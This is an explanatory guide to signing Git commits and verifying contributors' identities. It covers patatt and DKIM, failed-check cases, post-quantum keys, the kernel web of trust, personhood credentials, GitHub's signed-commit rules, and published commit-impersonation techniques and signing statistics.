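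SSH signing is the sensible default for a project that keeps its own list of contributors' keys. Anyone can set it up in a few minutes, and the only thing it lacks is a name for each key, which the list provides.

### Patches that arrive by email

Converting a commit into an emailed patch removes its signature, so the kernel's developers sign the email instead. Older ways of signing email with PGP interfere with code review, according to Ryabitsev, so kernel.org created patatt. Dana runs `patatt install-hook` once in the repository. Patatt then signs each patch Dana sends with `git send-email`, putting the signature in a header that mail programs normally don't display. The signature covers the sender, subject and body, including the patch. If Dana has already chosen a PGP key for Git, patatt uses that.

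The maintainer downloads the patch with another kernel.org tool, b4, which checks the signatures automatically and prints something like this:

```
✓ [PATCH] Fix off-by-one error in date parser
✓ Signed: openpgp/dana@example.org
✓ Signed: DKIM/example.org
```

The DKIM line refers to a different signature, which the mail server adds without any setup by Dana. Many mail servers sign every message they send and publish the matching public key in the domain name system. A valid DKIM signature shows that the message went out through the server for example.org and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. If that server requires users to log in and send only from their own address, the signature is decent evidence that the email came from Dana's account.

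A DKIM signature is weaker evidence than Dana's own signature, because whoever runs the server could sign a forged message, and so could an attacker who broke in. Attackers broke into kernel.org in 2011, and its administrators have since worked on the principle that they should trust developers and never servers. Genuine messages can also fail the DKIM check. A mailing list that adds a footer changes the signed text, and server operators replace their keys from time to time, after which old messages may be impossible to check. But most contributors never install patatt, so DKIM is often the only signature available for their patches.

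A patch signature covers less than a commit signature. It protects the changed lines, the few unchanged lines around them and the message, but not the rest of the project, so the maintainer can apply Dana's patch to a newer version of the code without making the signature invalid. The resulting commit does not include Dana's signature. Anyone who wants to check the signature later has to go back to the email, which is kept in the kernel's mailing list archive.

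### When the check fails

Most failed checks have an innocent explanation. The command `git log --format='%h %G?'` lists commits with a letter for the state of each signature, and GitHub gives a reason when somebody clicks on its "Unverified" label or asks for the commit through its programming interface. The usual cases look like this:

| What happened | Git's letter | On GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Dana didn't sign | `N` | No label, or "Unverified" if the committer has asked GitHub to flag unsigned commits |
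| Dana signed with PGP but never published the key | `E` | "Unverified", `unknown_key` |
| Dana signed with an SSH key that is not on the list | `U` | "Unverified", `unknown_key`, if the account lacks it too |
| The commit has an email address that doesn't belong with the key | `G` | "Unverified", `bad_email`, `unverified_email` or `no_user` |
| Dana's PGP key has expired | `Y` | "Unverified", `expired_key` |
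| Somebody changed the commit after Dana signed it | `B` | "Unverified", `invalid` |
| Somebody rebased the commit | `N` | As for an unsigned commit |
| Somebody squashed several commits on GitHub's website | `E` | "Verified", with GitHub's key |

Only `B` directly suggests tampering, though a faulty tool can also cause it. With the others, the maintainer can ask Dana to fix the problem and push again.

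An email mismatch is easy to cause. If Dana's work laptop has a different address in its Git settings, the commit carries that address while the key belongs to dana@example.org. Git's check still passes because it doesn't compare the two addresses. GitHub does compare them, and doesn't show its "Verified" label until Dana adds the address to the account or remakes the commit with the right one.

An expired PGP key affects old commits as well as new ones. Even if Dana signed a commit while the key was valid, GnuPG reports the key as expired when somebody checks the commit after the expiry date. If Dana extends the key and the maintainer downloads it again, the status letter goes back to `G`. GitHub avoids this by storing the result of its first successful check, so a commit that was "Verified" when Dana pushed it stays "Verified".

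Rebased commits lose their original signatures, but if the person rebasing has turned on automatic signing, the new commits carry that person's signature. GitHub's "Rebase and merge" button adds unsigned commits to the main branch. "Squash and merge" combines a pull request into one new commit, which GitHub signs with its own key and labels "Verified", even if the contributor never signed anything. A project that wants to keep the contributor's signature in its history can use an ordinary merge, which leaves the original commits unchanged.

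A script can also accept a commit that it should reject. For a PGP signature, `git verify-commit` reports success if the signature is mathematically valid, even when GnuPG can't confirm whose key it is. Ryabitsev's guide recommends a GnuPG setting that downloads missing keys automatically, which helps a person who reads the output. With that setting, a script that checks only whether the command succeeded would download a stranger's key and accept the commit. The maintainer can prevent this by setting `gpg.minTrustLevel` to `fully`. SSH signatures don't have this problem, because the same command fails if the key isn't on the list, although it still prints the word "Good".

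### Weak keys and weak hashes

Short keys are easier to break, so Ryabitsev's guide tells developers to replace any RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits. Programs also drop old signature methods. OpenSSH (2025) removed DSA, a weak method, in version 10.0, ten years after disabling it by default. A project should check its list for short RSA keys and DSA keys, because a contributor who made a key fifteen years ago may not have reviewed it since.

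The hash function can be weaker than the key. Most Git repositories still compute their IDs with SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Dana's signature covers the project's files only through these IDs, so an attacker could replace a file with another that has the same ID without invalidating the signature. The attacker would have to prepare both files in advance and get the harmless one accepted first. Git's version of SHA-1 detects the known methods of making such pairs and rejects the files. Git also supports repositories that use the stronger SHA-256, though converting an old project changes the ID of every commit.

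### Moving to post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA, Ed25519 and the related ECDSA, and until recently that was the main reason to replace them. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 have made replacing them more urgent. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies expect to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency had already urged operators of national security systems to speed up their own move and to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it.

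Nobody outside a small group knows whether the weak algorithms include any used to sign commits. If they do, an attacker could forge a trusted contributor's signature using only their public key, which anyone can download.

OpenSSH offers the most to people who sign commits. Version 10.6, released in October, enabled a hybrid method called `ssh-mldsa44-ed25519` (OpenSSH, 2026). Each signature contains two, one made with the post-quantum standard ML-DSA and one with Ed25519. Both must be valid, so a forger would have to break both. Anyone who made a key with the earlier experimental version has to make a new one.

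More changes followed within days of the NSA's call. rueda (2026), in *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)*, reports that the developer Damien Miller made the hybrid OpenSSH's first preference and added a second, stronger one, which is off by default. Miller also changed `ssh-keygen`'s default key type from Ed25519 to ECDSA with a 384-bit curve. According to Linuxiac's *OpenSSH Adopts New Cryptographic Defaults* (2026), the new default key type doesn't resist quantum computers, and none of the December changes has reached a stable release. The log entry gives no reason for the switch, and the preferred hybrid still includes Ed25519, so the switch doesn't show that Ed25519 is one of the broken algorithms.

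Git uses `ssh-keygen` for SSH signing, so a hybrid key should work for commits if the signer and the checker both have version 10.6. A platform such as GitHub must support the new key type before it can show these commits as verified. The signatures are also much bigger. The ML-DSA part alone takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, and an SSH signature includes the public key too. This adds roughly 5 kilobytes of text per commit, or a few hundred megabytes for a project with 100,000 commits.

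PGP users have fewer options. The main new feature of GnuPG 2.5 is Kyber, also known as ML-KEM. *GnuPG 2.5.13 released* (Koch, 2025) describes it as a post-quantum encryption algorithm, so it can't sign commits. *Megjelent a GnuPG 2.5.24* (charmed, 2026) reports the same emphasis in the September release. Someone who signs commits with GnuPG and wants post-quantum protection soon will probably have to switch to SSH.

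A post-quantum label doesn't guarantee security either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system uses HAWK, and it isn't one of NIST's standards, but the attack shows why OpenSSH's developers pair the new method with an old one.

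A maintainer needn't reject Ed25519 keys today. A signature on a pull request only has to be secure when the maintainer checks it, so if Ed25519 were broken next year, this year's checks would still be valid. But an attacker could then forge commits that look old. Once the tools support hybrid keys, a maintainer can protect the existing history by using one to sign a single tag (a named pointer to a commit) on the latest version. This signature covers every earlier commit, as far as the repository's hash function can be trusted.

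## Linking a signing key to a real person

Suppose a commit under Dana's name has a valid signature from a key that isn't on the project's list. The maintainer knows only that whoever holds the key approved the commit. The name on the key doesn't help much, since anyone can make a key under any name.

How much evidence the maintainer needs depends on what Dana wants to do. For a small fix, it may be enough to know that later pull requests come from the same source as this one. Listing the key makes that possible even if "Dana Okafor" is an invented name. Before letting Dana merge other people's changes, the maintainer will want to know that Dana is a real person who couldn't return under another identity after being banned.

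### Platform accounts

The easiest evidence to get is Dana's GitHub account. GitHub publishes the signing keys each user has uploaded, so a script can compare Dana's with the key in the commit. A match shows that whoever uploaded the key could log in to Dana's account. The account also has a verified email address, which means somebody with access to the mailbox followed a link that GitHub sent there.

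The maintainer therefore trusts GitHub and Dana's email provider. Keyless signing with gitsign relies on the same kind of login. Since 2023, GitHub has required most people who contribute code to use two-factor authentication, which makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't show who opened them.

A person can open an account in a few minutes. The operator of an AI agent can do so just as quickly, and can open several. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that email addresses, phone numbers and even hardware security devices aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two different people. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. The range is so wide that it gives little idea of the trade's size, but the trade does exist.

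An account's history is better evidence than the account itself. If Dana's account has six years of merged work in other projects, signed with the same key, the maintainer can read that work and ask those projects about Dana. Such a record still doesn't prove good intentions, since the attacker behind the xz backdoor spent years building one.

### The kernel's web of trust

Linux kernel developers vouch for each other's keys instead of relying on a platform. In a web of trust, people sign each other's keys after checking identity, so anyone can trace a stranger's key back to one they already know. To join the kernel's web, a developer needs signatures from two existing members, according to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's digital identity branch. The web mainly serves people with kernel.org accounts, who pass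 on other developers' work. A contributor doesn't need to join it to email a patch.

If Dana did want to join, getting a signature would go roughly like this.

1. Dana meets a member named Ben, usually at a conference, and shows an identity document.
2. Dana gives Ben the key's fingerprint, a 40-character digest that identifies the key.
3. Ben later downloads the key and compares the fingerprints.
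4. Ben signs Dana's key with the Certify key, the only part of a PGP key that can vouch for other people's keys. If Ben follows Ryabitsev's advice, that key is on an encrypted drive at home, so Ben has to fetch it first.
5. Ben emails the signed key, in encrypted form, to the address that the key names. Dana can open it only with access to both the mailbox and the private key.

Meeting in person matters more than it used to. Adler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI systems were getting better at producing faces and documents that pass remote checks, and cited a case in which a video call failed to expose a deception.

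The kernel's administrators accept a key only if it lies within five steps of the key of Linus Torvalds, where each signature is one step. GnuPG uses the same limit by default when it traces a key back to its user's own. Suppose that Dana collects signatures from Ben and from another member, Fay:

```
Torvalds → Ana → Ben → Dana              3 steps
Torvalds → Chidi → Emi → Fay → Dana      4 steps
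```

Only the shortest path counts, so Dana is three steps from Torvalds. If Dana signs Gil's key and Gil signs Hana's, Gil is at four steps and Hana at five, the limit. If Ben then loses his key and revokes it, Dana moves to four steps, Gil to five and Hana to six. Although nothing about Hana has changed, she is now past the limit until somebody closer to Torvalds than Gil signs her key.

The example also shows why two signatures are better than one. Suppose one signature in twenty rests on a careless check and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one bad signature is about 14% on the shorter path and 19% on the longer one, but the chance that both paths contain one is below 3%. Real mistakes are less independent because people often sign each other's keys at the same event.

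Members used to exchange their signed keys through public key servers. In 2019 attackers attached tens of thousands of junk signatures to a few well-known keys on those servers, which made the keys nearly unusable. Ryabitsev then began to keep the kernel developers' keys in a Git repository on kernel.org. A reader who posts as grawity (2019) explained in *Maintaining the kernel's web of trust* that the repository only stores the keys. The signatures on a key still determine whether it is valid.

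A path to Torvalds shows that several people believed a key belonged to the person it names, but not that Dana is a careful or honest programmer. Still, anyone who invents a contributor has to send somebody to a conference with a convincing passport. After the xz attack, a reader of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, proposed that Debian, a Linux distribution, shouldn't trust changes from new contributors until they had attended a key-signing party. The reader admitted that a hostile government could still plant a real person, and called the idea "hardly watertight, but better than no check".

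An AI agent can't attend a conference, but its operator can, and can then let the agent use the key. Meeting in person does make it hard for one operator to join under several names. But attending is expensive for honest newcomers, especially those who live far from where kernel developers gather, and few people would pay for a flight to get a small bug fixed.

### Keys that need a touch

A hardware key that requires a touch can show that someone was present when a signature was made, but not who it was. With an `ed25519-sk` SSH key, the device signs the digest of the content together with a counter and a set of flags, one of which is on only if someone touched the device. An attacker who has taken over the developer's computer can't turn that flag on afterwards without invalidating the signature.

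Dana can also create a key of this type that works without a touch, using the option `-O no-touch-required`. A project that wants to rely on touches therefore has to check the flag as well as the signature's validity. A program could also imitate such a device. The project can rule this out by checking a statement, signed by the device's manufacturer, that the key came from a genuine device. `ssh-keygen` can save this statement when it creates the key. Checking these statements for every contributor is a lot of work, and makes sense mainly for people who can merge.

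A signature from a PGP smartcard doesn't prove that a person approved it. According to Ryabitsev, the Linux Foundation gives a free card to anyone listed as a kernel maintainer. The card asks for a PIN when its owner first signs something, but it may then stay unlocked, so an agent on the same computer could go on signing. Some cards can also require a touch for every signature, but a PGP signature doesn't record whether the card was touched.

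A basic device costs around $30, and an agent's operator can buy one as easily as Dana can. Touching it takes a second. A single account sent DataFusion 12 pull requests in a few hours. If each had contained one commit, signing them all would have taken 12 touches. Most of these devices have no screen to show which commit the person is approving, and a touch doesn't show whether they wrote or read the code.

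Touch keys are still worth having for accounts that can merge, because they prevent a coding agent or malware from signing a hundred commits overnight with the owner's key.

### Personhood credentials

Of these methods, only the web of trust stops one person from appearing as many, and it makes everyone's name and connections public. Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which shows digitally that its holder is a real, unique person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government or an employer, grants it after a check that involves the offline world. A state could, for example, offer one to everyone with a tax number.

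"Personhood Credentials" (2024) sets two requirements for a credential that shows its holder is a real person. The issuer must give each person at most one credential and renew it regularly, so that stolen or transferred credentials stop working. The holder must also get a separate pseudonym for each service, and nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records.

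These requirements seem to conflict, since counting people normally means identifying them. The solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. As an example with small numbers, suppose Dana's secret is 7. The public value is the remainder when 2 to the 7th power is divided by 23, which is 13. Dana can prove knowledge of the secret as follows.

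1. Dana picks a random number, 4, and keeps it private. Dana sends the remainder of 2 to the 4th power divided by 23, which is 16.
2. The maintainer sends back a random challenge, 3.
3. Dana computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 3. (The divisor is 11 because the powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps when divided by 23.)
4. The maintainer raises 2 to the 3rd power and gets 8. The maintainer also multiplies 16 by the 3rd power of 13 and divides by 23. The remainder is 8 again, so the proof is valid.

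Dana's answer doesn't reveal the 7, because the unknown random number hides it. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, so they would succeed one time in 11. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing is practically impossible.

A personhood credential needs a proof of a longer statement, but the idea is the same. In one common design, it works like this:

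1. Dana's phone creates a secret, and the issuer signs it in concealed form after checking that Dana is a real person who hasn't enrolled before.
2. When Dana wants to join a project, the phone computes a pseudonym by hashing the secret together with the project's name.
3. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer has signed some secret, and that this secret and the project's name give this pseudonym. The proof also includes Dana's public signing key, so nobody can reuse it for a different key.
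4. The project checks the proof with the issuer's public key and looks for the pseudonym on its list. If it is new, the project adds the signing key.

If Dana enrols again with a new signing key, the same secret and project name produce the same pseudonym, so the project detects the repeat enrolment. Another project receives a different pseudonym and can't link it to the first, and Dana doesn't give either project a name.

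With such a system, a ban could last, and a limit of three open pull requests would apply to each person instead of each account. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that none has too much power. This weakens the limit, because a project that accepts five issuers lets a determined person hold five identities and keep 15 pull requests open.

It is hard to say how much slop a limit per person would stop. At least half of the accounts behind the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues flagged had submitted only one. The limit would have changed nothing for those accounts if each belonged to a different person, but it could have stopped a lot if a few people were behind many of them. GitHub's public data is not enough to tell which is true.

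Adler and colleagues assume that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break strong cryptography. The second assumption looks weaker since the December announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI, so both personhood systems and commit signing will need a way to replace their cryptographic algorithms.

This kind of credential also carries no information about its holder's reputation. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, therefore combine it with a "verifiable relationship credential", which one person issues to another to record that they know or have worked with each other. They define security by describing an ideal system that reveals nothing and allows no duplicates, and build protocols meant to match it. The holder can prove something like "I am a unique person, and people in this community vouch for me" without naming anybody.

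### First Person, OpenVTC and Linux ID

The Linux Foundation is trying to build such a link for the kernel. In October 2024, its head, Jim Zemlin, called on members to develop a way for developers to prove they are real people without a central identity database. The xz attack was his main example, but W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-08-12* (2025), the notes of a web standards group, also mentions concern about bot contributions.

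"First Person" refers to the overall project and its credentials, OpenVTC is the software, and Linux ID is the name for its use in the kernel. *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026), LF Decentralized Trust's announcement of a February session with the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, gives the aim as replacing the kernel's PGP web of trust. For Dana, the system would work roughly as follows.

1. Dana installs OpenVTC and creates a decentralized identifier, a permanent public name that leads to Dana's current keys. If Dana replaces a key, the identifier stays the same.
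2. Dana obtains a credential from a recognised issuer. Affinidi's *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, an article by the company that wrote much of the software, gives employers, governments and the Linux Foundation as examples.
3. Dana connects with a kernel maintainer. Their programs create private identifiers for this one relationship and exchange signed relationship credentials, which expire and which the issuer can withdraw.
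4. The kernel project, acting as a "verifiable trust community", issues Dana a membership credential. This counts as a personhood credential only if the project gives one to each unique person.
5. Dana can show the membership credential to another project, so a maintainer who has never met Dana can check that the kernel project accepts them.

OpenVTC also installs a Git signing program. According to OpenVTC's *The Trust Community CLI*, the signing program refuses to sign unless the program calling it has a name that starts with `git` or `ssh-keygen`, and it logs every attempt. This rule should block simple malware that calls the signing program directly. A coding agent would normally get past it because, like Dana, it commits by running `git commit`. The log would then show an ordinary request from Git.

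The software's one sizeable trial was a one-day event in February 2026, where about 200 people used an app based on the same ideas. Affinidi reports 251 connections between participants and 148 relationship credentials. LF Decentralized Trust reports more than 650 connections between people, plus more than 250 between people and AI agents, so Affinidi may have counted something else as connections. Conference visitors managed to use the app without training, but they had no reason to cheat.

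Kernel maintainers attended a workshop on the project that week. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab reported that the maintainers recognised the problem and saw promise in the approach, but the lab is a sympathetic source because it helped to draft the specification for relationship credentials. Affinidi describes Linux ID as still being explored. OpenVTC's developers released a substantial new version in May, with a full user interface and several security fixes.

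The plan was to have a kernel version ready for the maintainers to review at their summit in Prague on October 8, 2026. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) announced a talk on October 7 with a demonstration of a "fully functional, large implementation" that was ready for kernel.org to adopt. The kernel project does not appear to have adopted it, and neither the organisers nor the maintainers seem to have published a verdict. For now, kernel developers and everyone else have to rely on the older methods.

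| Method | Whom the maintainer trusts | What it costs Dana | Could an AI agent's operator pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform account | The platform and Dana's email provider | A few minutes | Yes, with many accounts |
| Web of trust | Everyone on the path to have checked properly | Meeting two members, possibly a long trip | Yes, in person, but it is hard to repeat under other names |
| Touch key | The device's manufacturer | About $30, and a touch for each commit | Yes |
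| Personhood credential | The issuer | An identity check | Yes, once per issuer |
| Linux ID | The issuer and the members who vouch for Dana | An identity check and knowing a member | Yes, until the members withdraw their support |

Most projects can accept account-based keys from people whose work a maintainer will review anyway. They can reasonably ask the few people who can merge for a long record of contributions or a personal meeting, and also require them to use a hardware key that must be touched to sign.

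### Objections to personhood credentials

When Thorsten Leemhuis, a kernel developer, posted extracts from the Linux Foundation's progress report, another developer asked whether this wasn't just the PGP web of trust, "like a 30 year old thing". Leemhuis answered that the new system was supposed to solve the old one's problems with automation and scale, but that he hadn't looked closely enough to say whether it did. The proposers have a fair practical case. Ryabitsev maintains the kernel's keys by hand, which most projects couldn't manage, and the new credentials can expire, move between projects and remain valid after a change of key.

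A relationship credential is still only as reliable as the checks made by the person who issued it. OpenVTC includes a test program, `robotic-maintainers`, that accepts every request and issues credentials automatically. It is meant for developers, but somebody could use a similar program to issue real credentials, and they would be just as valid mathematically. The Harvard group's prototype can add a confirmation from the device or from a witness, such as the organiser of an event, which makes it harder to fake a relationship.

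The new system improves most on the old one in privacy. The web of trust works only if everybody can see who signed whose key, and so who has met whom. The new system uses a private identifier for each relationship, so outsiders can't trace these connections. But contributors to open-source projects publish their code, their discussions and often their names, and a zero-knowledge proof can't hide any of that. Adler and colleagues also concede that people may speak less freely if they merely fear that a credential exposes them.

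People can also lend or sell their credentials. This happened in Idena, a cryptocurrency network that from 2019 required its members to prove regularly that they were human. According to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024), hidden pools of accounts soon formed. "Puppeteers" controlled most of them, and at best paid real people to pass the test and hand over their secret keys. Each participant in such a pool is a real, unique person and passes the test, but the test doesn't show who controls the account.

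Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" of this kind wherever one credential can unlock many accounts. They recommend limits per service and regular renewal, and argue that a cheat with one account does less damage than a cheat with a thousand. Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, makes a similar point about Linux ID, saying "it just raises the cost". This is a reasonable defence where an attacker needs many identities, but it is weaker against slop, because somebody who wants a few merged patches on their GitHub profile can use their own credential.

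For a small project, the most important objection is that such a system may turn honest people away. Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and that refugees may struggle to get a credential. A hostile government could also refuse to issue one to a critic. Adler and colleagues suggest offering a choice of issuers and using credentials for extra privileges instead of basic access. For example, a project could let anyone open one pull request and require a credential to open more.

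Whether requiring a credential would disadvantage anonymous contributors depends on a project's current rules. The kernel already refuses anonymous contributions, so a credential that hides the holder's name could help people who have good reasons not to reveal it. Most projects on GitHub don't ask contributors to identify themselves, so any credential would be a new hurdle for them.

### A verified person can still send unread code

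Dana could pass every check in the table and still sign forty lines written by a chatbot without reading them. Adler and colleagues say that personhood credentials aren't meant to remove AI-generated content from a service, and they also propose using them to let a person vouch for an AI agent that acts for them. In the Linux Foundation's design, each person has a software agent that exchanges credentials on their behalf, and this agent may be an AI system.

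Once a project knows who a contributor is, it can hold that person responsible. If someone wastes a reviewer's afternoon by submitting three patches in a row without reading them, a ban will keep them out, whereas today they could open another account. The reviewer still has to read the patches to discover the problem. Reviewers can't get a hint from Linux kernel commits either, now that the kernel's developers have dropped the line disclosing AI use.

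## Requiring signatures before code is merged

A maintainer who has decided which keys to trust still has to check every commit, and on a busy project somebody will eventually forget. Hosting platforms can automate part of this work. Administrators can turn on GitHub's "Require signed commits" setting for any branch, usually the main one, and public projects can use it for free. Atlassian's *Require signed commits* describes a similar option for Bitbucket, available only on the Premium plan.

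Suppose Dana sends the date parser fix, unsigned, to a project with this rule. Dana can still open the pull request, because the rule applies to the project's branch and not to Dana's fork. GitHub then disables the merge button until Dana signs every commit in the request, not just the latest. Ansible's *IMPORTANT*, a March 2026 announcement from the makers of a tool for managing servers, tells contributors to re-sign every commit on their branch and then force-push the result. If Dana's branch is called `date-fix`, these commands do it:

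```
git rebase --force-rebase -S main
git push --force-with-lease origin date-fix
```

The first command remakes each commit with a signature, and the second replaces the old commits on the fork.

The rule takes effect when somebody tries to merge, so it doesn't shorten the queue of pull requests. Maintainers are still notified of each unsigned, low-quality machine-generated pull request, and somebody still has to close it.

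### What GitHub checks

When somebody pushes to a branch that requires signed commits, GitHub checks every commit in the push, even those already on another branch, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. When somebody creates a branch covered by a ruleset, the newer way of protecting branches, GitHub checks only the commits that no other branch contains. Under the older branch protection rules, it checks none of them unless the administrator also restricts who can create matching branches. Administrators can exempt people, teams or apps from a ruleset.

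For each commit, GitHub needs a signature that it can verify. With a PGP or SSH key, this means:

1. The signature is valid for the commit's content and for a public key that somebody has uploaded to a GitHub account.
2. The committer's email address is one that the owner of that account has verified.
3. If the key is a PGP key, the same address also appears in the key.

X.509 users don't upload anything. GitHub accepts their signatures if the certificate leads back to an issuer on the list that Mozilla's browsers use.

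GitHub doesn't compare the key with the project's own list of trusted keys. A contributor who opened an account this morning, confirmed an email address and uploaded a new key would pass the check. A passing commit therefore shows only that the holder of some GitHub account approved it, which doesn't meet the requirement for a known key holder. The maintainer could already see which account opened the pull request, so the main gain is that the evidence is part of the commit and survives in copies of the repository.

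GitHub also checks the committer's address, not the author's, as its *Using a verified email address in your GPG key* explains. GitLab does the same, and its *Signed commits* states that signing "verifies only the committer's identity". Dana could put the maintainer's name and address in the author field, leave Dana's own address in the committer field, sign the commit and pass the check.

### The labels and vigilant mode

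GitHub shows the result of its check as a label beside the commit. Users can make the labels stricter for commits that carry their name by turning on "vigilant mode", which GitHub introduced in April 2021. The option is on the settings page for SSH and GPG keys, under the name "Flag unsigned commits as unverified", and is off by default. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* defines the labels as follows:

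| Label | Vigilant mode off | Vigilant mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | GitHub verified the signature | GitHub verified the signature, and no author other than the committer uses vigilant mode |
| Partially verified | Never appears | GitHub verified the signature, but an author who isn't the committer uses vigilant mode |
| Unverified | The commit has a signature that GitHub couldn't verify | The same, or the commit has no signature and its author or committer uses vigilant mode |
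| No label | The commit has no signature | Doesn't appear |

If Dana signs a commit that names the maintainer as author, GitHub labels it "Partially verified" if the maintainer uses vigilant mode and "Verified" otherwise. The signing rule accepts both labels. A maintainer who wants to catch this kind of forgery has to turn on vigilant mode and read the labels.

Vigilant mode only changes how commits are labeled and never blocks them. GitHub recommends it only for people who sign all their commits and use a verified email address, since it also flags their own unsigned work. Sharma and Kancherla (2025) note in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* that this includes old commits. A developer with ten years of unsigned work would see all of it marked "Unverified" as soon as they turned the mode on.

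A commit also stays "Verified" after the owner of its signing key revokes the key, because GitHub keeps the result of its first successful check. If a thief signs a commit with Dana's stolen key on Monday and Dana revokes the key on Tuesday, the commit stays "Verified". To find the thief's commits, the maintainer has to compare the time of the theft with the time of each check, which GitHub shows when the pointer is over the label.

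### When GitHub signs for the contributor

The signing rule also accepts the signature that GitHub puts on a squashed pull request with its own key.

In *(Un)signed commits*, Mergify, a company that sells software for merging pull requests automatically, describes a pull request with unsigned commits and a target branch that required signatures. GitHub's website blocked the merge, but a squash merge through GitHub's API succeeded. Mergify reported this as a security bug. GitHub's product team replied that the result was a single commit signed with GitHub's key, which the rule allows. GitHub doesn't treat its own signatures as "somehow 'less' verified" than those of users.

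The answer is consistent with the wording of the rule, which requires every commit that reaches the branch to have a verified signature, but not necessarily the contributor's. According to GitHub's page on rulesets, only the author of a pull request can squash and merge it into such a branch on the website. GitHub told Mergify that it might make the website and the API behave the same way, so a maintainer who depends on either behaviour should try it on a test repository first.

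GitHub's signature on a squashed commit shows that GitHub created the commit and that nobody has altered it since. Anyone who later wants to know who approved the merge has to rely on GitHub's records. Any signature the contributor made is on the original commits in the pull request, not in the main branch.

Squashing commits does not make the names in them more reliable. Since 2019, GitHub has listed the author of every commit in the pull request as a co-author of the squashed commit, according to its *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019). GitHub takes those names from the author fields, which contributors fill in themselves. If Dana typed somebody else's address into one of them, GitHub can sign a commit that lists that person as a co-author.

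GitHub's "Rebase and merge" button creates unsigned commits, because GitHub doesn't have the contributor's private key and doesn't add its own signature. The button therefore can't be used on a branch that requires signatures. A maintainer can instead rebase on their own computer, sign the new commits and push them.

Mergify advised turning off squash merging so that contributors' own signatures reach the main branch. At the time, administrators could turn it off only for a whole repository, but rulesets now let them choose which kinds of merge to allow on each branch.

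### Three ways to borrow somebody's name

The main purpose of signing commits is to prevent impersonation. Holtgrave and colleagues showed three ways to exploit GitHub's trust in the email addresses in commits.

- **Contributor spoofing.** An attacker offers a project a malicious commit under the name of somebody the project trusts, as in the fake Dependabot commit.
- **Reputation hijacking.** An attacker puts well-known developers' addresses on commits in the attacker's own repository, so that GitHub lists them as contributors and the repository looks trustworthy.
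- **Contribution hijacking.** An attacker finds an address in a respected project's old commits that no GitHub account uses, and adds it to the attacker's account. GitHub then credits the old commits to the attacker, even though the attacker never verified the address.

To estimate how many projects are open to spoofing, the researchers checked whether the account making each push was also the author and committer. Of the 7,546 projects with push records, 6,479 (85.9%) had at least one push where it wasn't both. A false name wouldn't stand out in these projects because mismatches are routine. The figure is an upper limit on exposure, not a count of attacks. It also covers only the projects with push records, although the paper's abstract reads as if it covered all 50,328 in the study.

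For contribution hijacking, the paper reports about 3 million commits that GitHub doesn't link to any account. It gives 573,043 as the number of addresses an attacker could claim, but this is the same as its count of all valid addresses in the collection. Many of those belong to existing accounts, so the true number is probably lower.

The researchers also found 4,107 unregistered email domains in the commits. An attacker who registered one could receive its mail, verify a former contributor's address on GitHub and upload a new signing key. GitHub would then label the attacker's commits "Verified" under the former contributor's address, and they would satisfy the signing rule.

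Requiring signatures stops an attacker from naming a trusted person as a commit's committer, but not as its author. It does not prevent reputation hijacking, because the attacker controls the repository and its settings. Vigilant mode helps if the developer being impersonated has turned it on.

GitHub closed the researchers' report in October 2024. It confirmed their demonstrations but said the features were working as intended and that it might make them stricter in future. Sharma and Kancherla also found the problem with unverified addresses. They add that once an attacker has claimed an address, its real owner can't add it to an account without help from GitHub's support staff. GitHub emails the owner, but advises anyone who didn't make the request to ignore the email.

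### How many people sign

Three studies have counted signatures, in very different collections of code.

Holtgrave and colleagues chose packages that at least five others depend on, from 17 package managers, and examined the full histories of the 50,328 projects behind them. Of 25.9 million commits, 15.7% had a signature, and 73% of those signatures came from GitHub's website key. People had signed 5.0% of the remaining commits. Excluding GitHub's key, 95.4% of committers had never signed a commit, 2.0% had signed all of theirs, and 72.1% of projects had no signed commits.

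These figures probably slightly understate how common signing is now. The projects are old, and their activity peaked in 2015, the year before GitHub introduced the "Verified" label. The researchers also counted each email address as a committer, so one person with three addresses counts three times. About 23% of the GitHub accounts in the study had uploaded a signing key, so it seems that many people who could sign don't.

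Sharma and Kancherla studied fewer projects over a shorter, more recent period. They chose 60 popular GitHub repositories, 15 each from machine learning, databases, security and web development, and collected the 869,437 commits on their main branches from April 2020 to December 2024. GitHub had verified the signatures on 33.27% of these commits. The researchers then removed commits made through the website and commits by bots, which they identified by checking each project's most active accounts by hand. Only 9.65% of the remaining commits had a verified signature. In the repository of the database Redis, removing the website and bot commits reduced the number of verified commits from 2,784 to one.

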